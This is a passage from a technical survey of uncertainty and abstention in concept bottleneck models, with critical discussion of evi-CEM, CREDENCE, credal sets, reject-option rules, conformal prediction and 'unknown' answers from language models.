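If u responds to disagreement among labels, it might at least help find individual labels that are wrong. Li and colleagues tested this on SkinCon, where annotators recorded redness much less often on dark skin than on light skin with the same disease. They compared SkinCon's labels with captions reviewed by dermatologists. Of 643 photographs labeled as having no redness, 188 had a caption that mentions it, so the annotators may have omitted it.

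They trained evi-CEM on SkinCon's labels and compared three ways of ranking the photographs by how suspect their labels were. The first used u. The second used a score from confident learning, which treats a label as suspect if a model trained without that image gives it a low probability. The third used training dynamics, averaging over training how strongly the model's predictions supported the label. As a baseline, they ignored the photograph and used only the share of images of the same disease that SkinCon labels with the concept.

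The table gives the AUC, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. The last row repeats the test for hyperpigmentation, or unusually dark patches.

| Labels under test | Disease only | Evidential u | Training dynamics | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redness, all skin tones | 0.723 | 0.483 | 0.646 | 0.633 |
| No redness, dark skin | 0.618 | 0.455 | 0.517 | 0.474 |
| No redness, light skin | 0.760 | 0.486 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
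| No hyperpigmentation, all skin tones | 0.749 | 0.664 | 0.751 | 0.672 |

For redness, u was no better than chance, and all three methods did worse than a baseline that used only the disease. The gaps to the baseline were clear with all skin tones combined, but some were uncertain within the smaller groups. For hyperpigmentation, u was better than chance, but no method clearly beat the baseline.

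Part of the reason is that u does not depend on the label being tested. If the model has strong evidence of redness in a photograph labelled "no redness", the label is highly suspect, but u is low because there is plenty of evidence. Confident learning and training dynamics would both flag this label. They fail when annotators consistently miss redness in similar photographs, because the model learns to predict "no redness" and its predictions match the wrong labels. Consistent errors also leave u low, as they would with MONET's labels.

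A caption that mentions redness does not prove that the label is wrong, and a caption may omit redness that is there. The dermatologists also suggested diagnoses, so they may have mentioned redness partly because they expected it with a particular disease, which would favour the baseline. This could explain some of the baseline's lead, but not why u did worse than the other two methods on the same photographs.

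Li and colleagues also found that confident learning, by default, flagged "redness present" labels as errors about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, and "redness absent" labels only about half as often. Correcting the dataset by these flags would remove a larger share of the "redness present" labels on dark skin, where they were already rarer, than on light skin.

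## Probability intervals and separate signals for ignorance and ambiguity

A network cannot learn from labels alone how much evidence it has about a concept. CREDENCE, a model by Mukherjee and colleagues, instead measures ignorance by how much several concept predictors disagree, and uses a separate output to learn about ambiguity from annotators' answers. It also gives each concept a range of probabilities, an idea from the theory of credal sets.

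### What an interval adds to a probability

*Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (2025) defines a credal set as a closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any mixture of two distributions in the set also belongs to it. For a yes-or-no concept, one number describes the distribution, so the credal set is an interval between a lower and an upper probability.

A probability of 0.5 for buff legs means that, among many such photographs, about half of the birds should have buff legs. If only 5% do, the probability was wrong. The interval [0, 1], however, is consistent with any frequency. A coin known to be fair has the interval [0.5, 0.5], while a coin that nobody has examined has [0, 1].

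The imprecise Dirichlet model, which the same paper uses, turns counts into intervals by allowing every possible base rate instead of fixing one. If n out of N similar birds have buff legs and the base rate has a weight of 2, the interval runs from n/(N + 2) to (n + 2)/(N + 2).

| Similar birds seen | With buff legs | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | [0, 1] |
| 18 | 0 | [0, 0.10] |
| 18 | 9 | [0.45, 0.55] |
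| 998 | 499 | [0.499, 0.501] |

These intervals are another form of the opinions in subjective logic. The lower end is the belief b, the upper end is 1 − d, where d is the disbelief, and the width is the uncertainty mass u. The interval does not depend on a base rate, so a model with no evidence about a rare concept does not have to assign it a low probability.

Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?*, showed that the size of a credal set is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty when there are two possible answers, but less so when there are more. The width of a probability interval is therefore a suitable measure of ignorance for yes-or-no concepts. A neural network has no count of similar images, so it must produce the interval another way.

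### Five predictors on one encoder

CREDENCE, which Mukherjee and colleagues published at the language-processing conference ACL in July 2026, predicts concepts from text. A pretrained language model, called the encoder, converts the text into a vector. In the main version, training leaves the encoder unchanged, or "frozen". Five small networks, called heads, each predict every concept from the vector.

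The heads' agreement is informative only if the heads differ, so the researchers gave them different capacities, dropout rates and ways of summarising the words. All five learn from the same concept labels.

For each concept, the lowest and highest of the five outputs form the interval, and the variance of all five is the epistemic signal. The task predictor, a single linear layer, receives only their mean. Another head outputs the aleatoric signal, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how ambiguous the concept is in the text.

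For the concept "the service was good" and the review "The waiter was efficient, I suppose," the table shows two sets of outputs that the heads might give.

| Outputs of the five heads | Mean | Interval | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.60 | [0.45, 0.75] | 0.0100 |
| 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 | 0.60 | [0.58, 0.62] | 0.0002 |

An ordinary model would output 60% in both cases. In CREDENCE, the first row suggests that the model has not learned to handle such sentences. In the second row, the heads agree on 60%, and the ambiguity head is needed to show whether readers would disagree.

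The intervals are much narrower in practice than the theory suggests. On the CEBaB restaurant reviews, their average width was 0.112. More than half of the concept labels there are "unknown", mostly because the review does not mention the aspect. If the model gave [0, 1] whenever the text held no evidence, the average width would be above 0.5.

The heads are unlikely to disagree about a missing aspect, because they can all learn the same base rate. If one bird in twenty has buff legs, five heads might all output 0.05 for the bird in the grass, and the interval would be as narrow as it is for red legs in plain view.

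The width also depends on choices unrelated to the evidence. In the researchers' tests, five identically configured heads gave an average width of 0.023, about a fifth of the width from the varied heads. Going from three heads to 20 widened the intervals from 0.078 to 0.195, and adding a head to an existing set can never narrow the range between the lowest and highest output. The paper also lists a width of 0.034 for a single head, although its lowest and highest outputs should be the same. The intervals are best read as a measure of how much these particular heads disagree, and they are not guaranteed to contain the true frequency.

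### How well disagreement reveals errors

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the epistemic signal by averaging the variance over the four concepts in each review and correlating it with whether the final prediction was wrong. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. With RoBERTa, a mid-sized encoder, CREDENCE scored 0.287 on CEBaB, compared with 0.189 for an ensemble of five separately trained concept bottleneck models and 0.201 for an ordinary deep ensemble without concepts.

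These correlations are easier to judge as AUCs. Both concept models were wrong on about 29% of the reviews. At that error rate, CREDENCE's correlation of 0.287 means that a random wrong prediction has a higher variance than a random correct one about 68% of the time. For the ensemble of concept models, the figure is about 62%. CREDENCE's signal is better, but still a weak guide to any single prediction. The researchers call its correlation moderate.

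The correlation varied between datasets. On HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for toxicity, it was 0.267, compared with 0.184 for the ensemble of concept models. On GoEmotions, a collection of comments labelled for 28 emotions, it was only 0.071, compared with 0.052 for the ensemble. Replacing RoBERTa with language models of up to 8 billion parameters did not help on CEBaB.

CREDENCE's five heads share one encoder, which makes it smaller and faster than five separate models. It has 126 million parameters and takes 1.4 times as long to run as a single concept bottleneck model, while five separate models have 625 million parameters and take five times as long.

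Because the heads share an encoder, their variance can also be low when they are wrong. If the encoder gives "not bad" nearly the same vector as "bad", all five heads are likely to make the same mistake. Mukherjee and colleagues found such errors among the reviews on which the heads agreed, including "not bad" read as negative. Even in the group with low variance and low ambiguity, 21.2% of the predictions were wrong.

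They address this by making the heads more varied. With identically configured heads, the correlation with errors was 0.087. Varying only the adapter rank, which sets a head's capacity, raised it to 0.212. Also varying dropout and how the words are summarized raised it to 0.287. Variety matters more than the number of heads, but it cannot restore a distinction that the encoder has lost.

It is also unclear whether the variance measures a shortage of data. Shen and colleagues trained their models on different random subsets of the data, whereas CREDENCE's heads are all trained on the same examples and differ because of their design. The experiments did not test whether the variance falls as the training set grows.

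### What the ambiguity head learned

The result for the ambiguity head looks much stronger. Its output correlated at 0.785 with the share of annotators who chose "unknown" for a concept, compared with 0.356 for the best baseline, the ensemble of concept models.

The comparison is uneven because the head was trained on "unknown" labels, which none of the baselines used, and the score measures how well it predicts the rate of "unknown" answers. When the researchers removed the head and used disagreement among CREDENCE's other heads instead, the correlation fell to 0.356, the same as the best baseline. The whole advantage therefore comes from the extra supervision. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary concept model with one more output trained on the same labels.

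Mukherjee and colleagues present the need for supervision as a finding. They argue that a model can be confused about what people find obvious and confident about what people dispute, so no arrangement of predictors can replace data on human judgements. The experiment supports this. A version that learned to estimate its own prediction noise without annotators' answers reached 0.523, which is better than disagreement among heads but far below 0.785.

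The larger question is what the labels mean. The researchers describe "unknown" as a sign that annotators could not determine a concept's value, and the head as detecting texts on which people cannot agree. But Abraham and colleagues define the label to mean that the text does not mention the aspect, and five readers can agree completely on that.

Across the four aspects, the head's correlation rose with the share of "unknown" answers, from 0.72 for food, where 25% of answers were "unknown", to 0.83 for noise, where 76% were. A head that detects when an aspect is not mentioned would produce this pattern.

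Review length is consistent with this. Reviews in the high-ambiguity groups averaged 4.2 words, compared with 12.1 in the others, and a four-word review has little room to mention four aspects. "Been there many times." mentions none of them and scored 0.98 for ambiguity. "Best restaurant in the city!" is an exception, since it also mentions none but scored only 0.08.

Another experiment partly supports the researchers' interpretation. They trained the head on the entropy of the annotators' votes, which is zero when all five choose "unknown", and the correlation was still 0.756. If they also scored this head against the rate of "unknown" answers, disagreement and "unknown" answers must often occur together. This is plausible, since readers may differ over whether a vague remark counts as a comment on the service.

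A head that detects missing evidence may be more useful for distinguishing "cannot tell" from "absent" than one that detects disagreement. It indicates that the input contains no evidence about the concept, which the intervals don't show. CUB's "not visible" codes could train the same kind of head for birds. The bird in the grass would then have a narrow interval around 0.05 and a high value from the extra head, while the bird on the rock would have low values for both. Calling the extra value "ambiguity" would be misleading, because birdwatchers would all agree that the legs are out of sight.

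### Sending each case to a different response

Mukherjee and colleagues use the two signals to sort whole reviews into four groups. They split each signal at its median, so half of the reviews always count as high on that signal, however good the model is.

| Disagreement among heads | Ambiguity | Response | Accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Automate | 78.8% | "The service was fantastic and the food was very good." |
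| High | Low | Collect training data | 56.6% | "Lobster Mac & Cheese is incredible. Service was terrible." |
| Low | High | Human review | 85.7% | "Disappointing." |
| High | High | Abstain | 65.3% | "Been there many times." |

The four accuracies average 71.6%, the same as the model's overall accuracy, so the groups are probably about equal in size. If so, accuracy is about 82% when the heads agree and 61% when they disagree. Predictions are slightly more accurate when ambiguity is high, at about 76% compared with 68% when it is low.

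The rule therefore sends people the group in which the model makes the fewest mistakes. A person would find about 14 wrong predictions in 100 reviews from this group, compared with about 43 in 100 from the group set aside for collecting data.

The researchers call this a paradox, and argue that the ambiguity signal measures disagreement among people, not how hard the prediction is. The model may correctly predict a review's clear majority label even though some users could reasonably object to that label. On this view, human review is meant to settle matters of judgement, and the ignorance signal should be used to catch errors.

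That answer is unconvincing because the signal measures how often annotators marked individual aspects as "unknown", not how often they disagreed about the final label. Readers can easily agree that the review "Disappointing." is negative, but they cannot tell from it whether the food was cold, and having a person reread the text would not supply that fact.

The task predictor labels this group accurately, even though its only inputs are the four concept means and these reviews express few of the concepts or none. The concept scores must therefore reflect a review's general mood even when the review doesn't mention the aspect, so a low score for food may mean only that the diner was unhappy.

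The advice to collect more data has better support, because accuracy is lowest where the heads disagree and the text is explicit. Many of these reviews praise one aspect and criticise another. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the model's trouble combining opinions that are individually clear. But the variance comes from the concept predictions, before the task predictor combines anything. The difficulty may instead lie in matching each opinion to the right aspect. Training on more mixed reviews could help with either problem, although the researchers did not test this.

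On CEBaB, replacing predicted concepts with their true values raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points when the concepts with the highest ambiguity were corrected, and by 6.4 points when those with the most disagreement among heads were corrected. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the gains were 19.1 and 2.1 points.

The researchers conclude that ambiguous concepts matter most to the final label and that people should correct them first. Several details weaken this conclusion. The paper describes replacing the top five concepts, but CEBaB has only four, so both strategies would have corrected all four and produced the same gain. The CEBaB figures come from a single run. The results also omit random selection, the paper's third strategy, so they do not show whether correcting the concepts with the most disagreement is better than correcting concepts chosen at random.

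Mukherjee and colleagues' explanation, that annotators disagree about exactly those concepts that strongly influence the label, does not work for SST-2. That dataset has no record of annotator disagreement, and a language model generated its concept labels, yet the ambiguity signal produced its largest gain there. On CEBaB, the true value of an aspect that a review doesn't mention, such as food, is "unknown", so inserting it cannot show whether the food was good. It can only replace a guess that the task predictor would otherwise rely on. That correction may be useful, but for a different reason from the one the paper gives.

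### A credal set with a learned size

In the companion paper *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models* (February 2026), Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues build credal sets without an ensemble. They note that most methods calculate both kinds of uncertainty from the same predicted probabilities, so the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. They instead give each kind its own head and training signal, so that improving one estimate cannot directly change the other.

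A frozen encoder feeds three heads through separate projections, which a penalty keeps from overlapping. The first head outputs the centre μ of the credal set in terms of logits, the second outputs its size along each dimension, and the third outputs the ambiguity. The set contains the probabilities for every vector of logits z that satisfies

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ≤ 1,

where Σ is a diagonal matrix of the squared sizes. This describes an ellipsoid around μ. The epistemic signal is the logarithm of Σ's determinant, which grows with the ellipsoid's volume.

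The same volume in logits can correspond to different widths in probability. For a yes-or-no concept with a single logit, a size of 1 gives the interval [0.27, 0.73] around a probability of 0.5, but about [0.95, 0.99] around 0.98. The model's measure of ignorance would be the same in both cases. Sale and colleagues' finding about volume is a further reason for caution when each concept has three possible values, as in CEBaB.

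The February model's ambiguity head learns to predict the entropy of the annotators' votes, whereas CREDENCE's learns to predict whether the label is "unknown". The table compares these targets for five votes on one aspect.

| Votes | Target in CREDENCE | Target in the February model |
|---|---|---|
| Five "positive" | 0 | 0 |
| Five "unknown" | 1 | 0 |
| Three "positive", two "unknown" | 0 | 0.67 |
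| Three "positive", two "negative" | 0 | 0.67 |
| Three "unknown", one "positive", one "negative" | 1 | 0.95 |

If everyone agrees that a review doesn't mention noise, the review is fully ambiguous under one model and not ambiguous at all under the other. The February target comes closer to the usual meaning of aleatoric uncertainty, but it doesn't distinguish conflict between "positive" and "negative" from doubt about whether the reviewer mentioned the aspect, since both give 0.67.

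#### An epistemic signal trained on errors

CREDENCE measures ignorance by disagreement, while the February model has a size head trained to predict how far the model's concept prediction is from the label. The researchers added this error target because the size was nearly the same for every input without it. A second loss term keeps the sets from drifting too far from a standard size.

Error is not the same as ignorance. Suppose that a concept is present in a share q of the texts that the network cannot tell apart, and that the model correctly outputs q. Its average distance from the labels is then

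q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

which is 0.5 when the labels are evenly divided. A larger dataset of the same kind would not reduce this, so the size head would keep reporting high epistemic uncertainty about a case that the model already predicts as well as possible. The paper's own definition, the divergence between the true distribution and the predicted one, would give zero. One of its proofs subtracts the ambiguity from the error first, but the training loss does not.

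The main results on 886 CEBaB test reviews nevertheless look good. In the table, "Credal Bayesian" is the best earlier method based on credal sets.

| Correlation | Deep ensemble | Credal Bayesian | February model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two signals | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Epistemic signal with errors | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguity signal with annotators' entropy | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

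As with CREDENCE, the last row compares a head trained on the annotators' votes with methods that were not trained on them. Without that supervision, the February model's correlation was between 0.25 and 0.28, lower than the deep ensemble's.

The researchers also used MAQA*, a set of 468 factual questions that can have several valid answers. They estimated the true ambiguity from how often each answer appears alongside the question's keywords in Wikipedia, rather than from annotators' opinions. The ambiguity signal reached 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the deep ensemble. When the questions were sorted into the same four groups, the model's accuracy was again highest for human review, at 83%, followed by 76% for automation, 66% for data collection and 60% for abstention.

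#### Weaker results in later runs

A later version of the paper includes runs that make the headline figures less certain. In single runs on CEBaB without an optional penalty for correlated signals, the epistemic signal's correlation with errors was between about 0 and 0.03, instead of 0.35, and the ambiguity signal's correlation with annotators' entropy was about 0.35, instead of 0.74. Accuracy was also much lower, at about 59% instead of 82%, so the setups must differ in more than the penalty. On GoEmotions, the ambiguity signal no longer tracked the annotators' votes, which Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues attribute to the sparse labels for its 28 emotions.

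Another test in that version gives reason to doubt that a low correlation between the signals is the right goal. On MAQA*, removing the separate projections and the penalty raised the correlation between the two signals from 0.07 to 0.85, and improved the ambiguity signal's match with the Wikipedia-based measure from 0.45 to 0.91. Questions with several valid answers may be the ones that the model often gets wrong. If so, two accurate signals should rise together, and reducing their correlation makes at least one of them less accurate.

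## Turning scores into "present", "absent" or "cannot tell"

People reading an explanation usually want a word for each concept, so developers have to convert scores, masses or intervals into "present", "absent" or "cannot tell". The table applies four conversion rules to three cases, assuming the underlying models work as intended. A conformal set lists every answer the model cannot rule out at a chosen error rate.

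| Rule | Hidden legs, buff legs common (score 0.50) | Hidden legs, buff legs rare (score 0.05) | One leg looks buff, one red (score 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cut-offs on the score | Cannot tell | Absent | Cannot tell |
| Cut-off on uncertainty mass, then on the score | Cannot tell, no evidence | Cannot tell, no evidence | Cannot tell, conflict |
| Conformal set | Both answers or none | Absent | Both answers or none |
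| Trained third class, "not visible" | Not visible | Not visible | Present or absent |

A fifth option is to ask a language model and let it answer "unknown". This option is not in the table because the result depends too much on the model and the prompt.

### Two cut-offs on one score

The simplest rule is to answer "present" for scores above 0.8, "absent" for scores below 0.2 and "cannot tell" in between. These cut-offs follow from a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for "cannot tell". At a score of s, "present" is wrong with probability 1 − s, so its expected penalty is lower than that of "cannot tell" only if s is above 0.8. Likewise, "absent" has a lower expected penalty than "cannot tell" only if s is below 0.2. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, call this Chow's rule and describe it as optimal.

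Stricter cut-offs produce fewer wrong answers but more "cannot tell" results. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, compares this trade-off to a family doctor's choice between risking a wrong diagnosis and spending time and money referring the patient to a specialist.

The rule assigns "absent" to hidden legs with a score of 0.05. Judged by penalties alone, this is correct, because the answer is wrong only one time in twenty, but it is misleading as a description of what the photograph shows. Developers can partly fix this by raising the penalty for missed concepts. If the penalty for a wrong "absent" is 10, the cut-off for "absent" falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the hidden legs become "cannot tell". But visible legs that score 0.05 because they are probably not buff also become "cannot tell".

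*Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso, 2022) applied one cut-off to a whole list of concepts. If no concept scored above 0.75, the model gave no explanation and predicted the final label directly from the image. In one test, the model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, with the ten digits as concepts. It explained 96% of its predictions when training included every concept label, but only 0.1% when three-quarters of the labels were missing. The few explanations it still gave were all correct.

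Counting missing labels as "absent" during training would explain this drop. A digit labelled in only a quarter of its images should then score about 0.25, far below the cut-off. The rule also suits digits better than birds. Each picture contains exactly one digit, so a high score for one digit rules out the other nine, whereas a bird's wing colour, even when clearly visible, does not determine its leg colour.

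### Checking the evidence before the score

Evidential models allow a two-step rule. If the uncertainty mass u is above 0.5, the answer is "cannot tell" for lack of evidence. Otherwise, the two cut-offs apply to the probability, and a value between them usually means the evidence conflicts.

With a base rate of 0.05, the opinion without evidence in the earlier table is labelled "cannot tell" at the first step, the one with mostly negative evidence is labelled "absent", and the one with evenly divided evidence is labelled "cannot tell" because of conflict. The order of the steps matters because checking the probability first would label the opinion without evidence "absent".

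A middling probability can also come from moderate evidence on one side. For example, a belief of 0.5, a disbelief of 0 and a u of 0.5 give a probability of 0.525 at this base rate, even though no evidence conflicts. A more direct test for conflict is whether belief and disbelief are both above some level, such as 0.2.

This is the only rule in the table that separates ignorance from conflict, but it works only if u measures evidence. In evi-CEM, the evidential model for skin concepts, u cannot be high when the score is 0.05, so the rule always labels a rare hidden concept with that score "absent". With perfect training, a cut-off of 0.5 on u also has the same effect as cut-offs of about 0.25 and 0.75 on the score, so the first step adds nothing.

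CREDENCE's ambiguity head, trained on "unknown" labels, could also do the first step. CREDENCE's intervals are less suitable because they can be narrow even for a concept the input doesn't show.

### Conformal sets

In conformal prediction, developers choose an error rate, and the method uses held-out examples to set the cut-offs. For an error rate of 10%, they might take 99 photographs that the model did not see in training and compare its scores with the correct labels. Each photograph gets a nonconformity score, commonly 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct answer. If the model gives "buff legs" a probability of 0.8, the nonconformity score is 0.2 for a bird that has buff legs and 0.8 for one that doesn't.

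The threshold is the 90th smallest of these 99 scores, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. For a new photograph, the conformal set includes every answer whose nonconformity score is at or below the threshold. If the new photograph is like the others, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. The correct answer therefore has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90 and being included in the set.

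| Concept score | Set at a threshold of 0.7 | Set at a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Present | Present |
| 0.50 | Present and absent | Empty |
| 0.05 | Absent | Absent |

At a threshold of 0.7, the set includes any answer with a probability of at least 0.3. A concept score of 0.5 gives "present" and "absent" a probability of 0.5 each, so the set contains both. At a threshold of 0.3, an answer needs a probability of at least 0.7, so the same score leaves the set empty. Both results mean "cannot tell", so either threshold is equivalent to cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7 on the concept score.

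#### What an empty set means

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret an empty set as a sign that the input is unfamiliar, and a set with both answers as a sign that it is ambiguous. This would help separate the specimen in the drawer from the bird in the evening sun, but it does not work with the nonconformity score used above. Middling scores give both answers if the threshold is above 0.5 and an empty set if the threshold is below 0.5, so the same model never produces both kinds of set. Which kind it produces depends on how well it did on the held-out photographs.

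A nonconformity score based on distance can produce both empty sets and sets containing both labels. In one experiment, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues used the distance to the nearest example with the same label. The specimen in the drawer may be far from every example of either label, which would leave the set empty, while the bird in the evening sun may be close to examples of both. The bird in the grass is probably also close to both, because some birds with hidden legs are labelled "present" and others "absent". Distance can therefore reveal unfamiliar images but doesn't separate hidden legs from conflicting evidence.

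*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) applies the same idea to final labels. Its model learns an ideal list of concepts for each class and measures how far an image's concept scores are from each list. The image gets the label of every class whose list is close to its scores, so it can get several labels, or none if all the lists are far away.

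#### What coverage promises

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct answer. The 90% guarantee is an average over new examples and over possible held-out samples. It holds if the new examples are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every order of the examples is equally likely, so it doesn't extend to museum specimens if the held-out photographs show live birds. With 99 held-out examples, the true coverage of one particular threshold typically lies between about 87% and 93%.

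Nor does the promise apply to the single answers that people are most likely to rely on. A set with both answers is never wrong and an empty set always is, which led Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues to the formula

error rate of single answers = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single answers,

where ε is the chosen error rate. If ε is 10%, no set is empty and 40% of the sets contain a single answer, then 25% of those single answers are wrong. The formula is exact in an idealised setting, where the correct label becomes known after each prediction, and needs adjusting for a fixed set of held-out examples.

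Average coverage can be misleading for rare concepts. Suppose one bird in twenty has buff legs and a model gives every photograph a score of 0.05 for buff legs. About 94 of the 99 held-out birds then have a nonconformity score of 0.05, and the other five have 0.95. The 90th smallest score is 0.05, so every set contains only "absent". Coverage is 95%, higher than guaranteed, but the model has learned nothing about legs and the set is wrong for every buff-legged bird.

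A category-wise version, or Mondrian conformal prediction, gives each answer its own threshold and guarantee. Suppose developers hold out 99 buff-legged birds, 20 of which have hidden legs and a score of 0.05. The 90th smallest nonconformity score among these birds is then 0.95, so "present" stays in the set whenever the concept score is at least 0.05. The bird in the grass now gets both answers, while the bird on the rock, with a score of 0.001, still gets only "absent".

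This corrects the answer for rare hidden concepts only if the held-out labels give the true colour of hidden legs. If annotators recorded hidden legs as "not buff", the held-out "present" group contains no birds with hidden legs. The rule also gives both "present" and "absent" for visible legs with a score of 0.05, so it cannot show why the model cannot tell.

### Conformal sets for whole lists of concepts

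Giving each concept its own set does not guarantee that all the sets contain the right answer at once. One solution is to divide the permitted error among the concepts. With 112 bird concepts and a joint error rate of 10%, each set may miss the right answer in only about 0.09% of cases. The ranking method then needs at least 1,119 held-out examples, and with fewer it has to put both "present" and "absent" in every set.

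*Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates one nonconformity score for the whole list by adding up the gaps between the predicted scores and the concept values. Its guarantee covers the full set of relevant concepts. However, adding the gaps makes the result for each concept depend partly on how clear the others are, so a clear concept can look doubtful. Suppose three concepts score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98 and the threshold is 1. Changing the second from "present" to "absent" gives a total gap of 0.05 + 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.97, so the set still allows "absent" for that concept. If the first concept had scored 0.50, the same change would have given a total of 1.42, which exceeds the threshold.

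#### Using logical rules to shorten the list

*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) studies models that derive the final label from concepts by fixed logical rules. Its method, COCOCO, builds one conformal set of concept combinations and another of final labels, then removes any combination whose label is not in the label set and any label that no remaining combination produces. Suppose the task is to add two handwritten digits, the concept set is {(3, 5), (3, 6), (4, 6)} and the label set is {8, 9, 12}. COCOCO drops (4, 6), because its sum, 10, is not in the label set, and 12, because no remaining pair adds up to it. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that one round of removals is always enough to make the two sets consistent.

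The table shows results for three datasets with a target coverage of 90%. Size is the average number of concept combinations in the set, and coverage is the share of cases whose set contains the correct combination.

| Dataset | Coverage of the single best combination | Size before removal | Coverage before removal | Size with COCOCO | Coverage with COCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.47 | 5.30 | 0.91 | 2.90 | 0.83 |
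| RIVAL-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 0.43 | 6.33 | 0.92 | 5.85 | 0.84 |
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.18 | 75.06 | 0.90 | 53.49 | 0.83 |

The sets get smaller, but coverage falls below 90%. If the label set misses the correct label, COCOCO can remove the correct concepts along with it. With a 10% error rate for each set and complete, correct rules, the guaranteed coverage is only 80%. The chest X-ray result is useful because a doctor can compare three combinations, but a list of 53 combinations for four aspects of a restaurant review is of little help to a reader.

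Developers can also limit the size of the sets and let the method estimate the coverage. For the chest X-rays, with limits of two labels and five concept combinations, the sets contained 1.80 labels and 3.57 combinations on average. Coverage was 0.91 for the labels and 0.89 for the combinations, above the guaranteed 0.82 and 0.77. This version also avoids dividing the error among the concepts.

Logical rules can also hide a lack of evidence. The final label for the chest X-rays is the number of symptoms present. If the label set contains only "two" and all but one of the symptoms are known, the last one follows by arithmetic, even if the image does not show whether it is present. The set then gives a single answer for that symptom, without indicating that the answer was calculated.

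#### Concept labels from a language model

*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) uses conformal methods earlier in the process, to create training labels. A language model lists useful concepts for each class, such as the features of a goldfish. An object detector then searches each image for the concepts of its class and gives every match a confidence score. The method keeps matches that score above a cut-off calibrated on held-out images.

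The guarantee covers the average of three losses, which measure whether the selected concepts fit the image better than those of other classes, represent the full list for the class, and differ enough from each other. None of the losses compares a concept label with a person's judgement of the image, so the guarantee doesn't mean that 90%, or any other share, of the labels are correct.

Concepts that score below the cut-off get a label of 0, as do concepts the detector did not search for because they belong to other classes. A goldfish's tail would count as "absent" whether it was hidden or missing, so a model trained on these labels learns the same confusion as one trained on species-level labels.

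### Is a trained "unknown" an abstention or another answer?

A model can also learn "cannot tell" from labels. *CheXpert* (2019), the paper that introduced the chest X-ray collection, tests this. For each finding, the model outputs probabilities for "positive", "negative" and "uncertain", and the natural rule is to choose the highest. A model could be trained similarly on the CUB bird photographs, with the code "not visible" as the third class. For the bird in the grass, it might give "present" 0.01, "absent" 0.09 and "not visible" 0.90.

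This solves the problem of rare concepts, because the probability of "not visible" depends on how often annotators chose it for similar photographs, not on how many birds have buff legs. But the third class can separate ignorance from conflict only if the labels distinguish them. According to *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025), the software that created the CheXpert labels recognises uncertainty only from explicit wording such as "possibly" and cannot distinguish between types of uncertainty. A blurred image and contradictory signs can therefore get the same label.

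Researchers can disagree about whether a "cannot tell" output counts as abstention. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, distinguishes "attached" abstention, in which a separate rule rejects some inputs or predictions, from "merged" abstention, in which the model learns to abstain as part of its task. Cut-offs and conformal sets are attached, and a trained third class is merged. Schuster counts both as abstention but calls the merged kind "simply one additional output among others and in this sense one additional answer".

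"Not visible" can be counted as another answer because it is a claim about the photograph and can be false. The model can also be unsure about it. If the model gives "not visible" 0.40, "absent" 0.35 and "present" 0.25, choosing the highest probability produces a definite "not visible" even though the model has no firm prediction. But the output doesn't commit to "present" or "absent", which may be all a reader needs from an abstention.

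The distinction matters most for unfamiliar images. We have no particular reason to expect a "not visible" class trained on birds in grass to respond to the specimen in the drawer, whose legs are in plain view. Schuster notes that developers can label unusual images by hand, such as pictures of cats for a model that identifies dog breeds. But they cannot collect examples of everything unfamiliar. It therefore seems best to treat "not visible" as the answer to a separate question about the image, and to keep an abstention rule for when all three answers are uncertain.

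Tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often treat abstention as another answer too. One test that *Dr. No* (2026) uses adds "Unanswerable" to the options and counts it as correct when the image does not settle the question. A single option can merge the two cases that a concept model needs to separate. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) lists why 926 questions about images were unanswerable. The relevant thing was hidden or not visible in 44% of them and not in the scene at all in 9.5%, and a question could have several reasons. Both are reasons not to answer a question about the colour of a dog's collar, but for the concept "has a collar", a hidden collar means "cannot tell" and a dog without one means "absent".

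### Offering "unknown" to a language model

Language models and vision-language models can judge concepts without special training if the prompt lists "present", "absent" and "unknown" as options. But adding the third option can change how often they answer "present" or "absent".

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three language models 1,000 logic questions whose correct answers were all "true" or "false". Adding "Unknown" as an option reduced accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions. Some of this drop was inevitable because every "Unknown" counted as wrong. If the models would otherwise have guessed at random on those questions, they would have got about half of them right, so choosing "Unknown" instead would have lowered accuracy by about 17 points.

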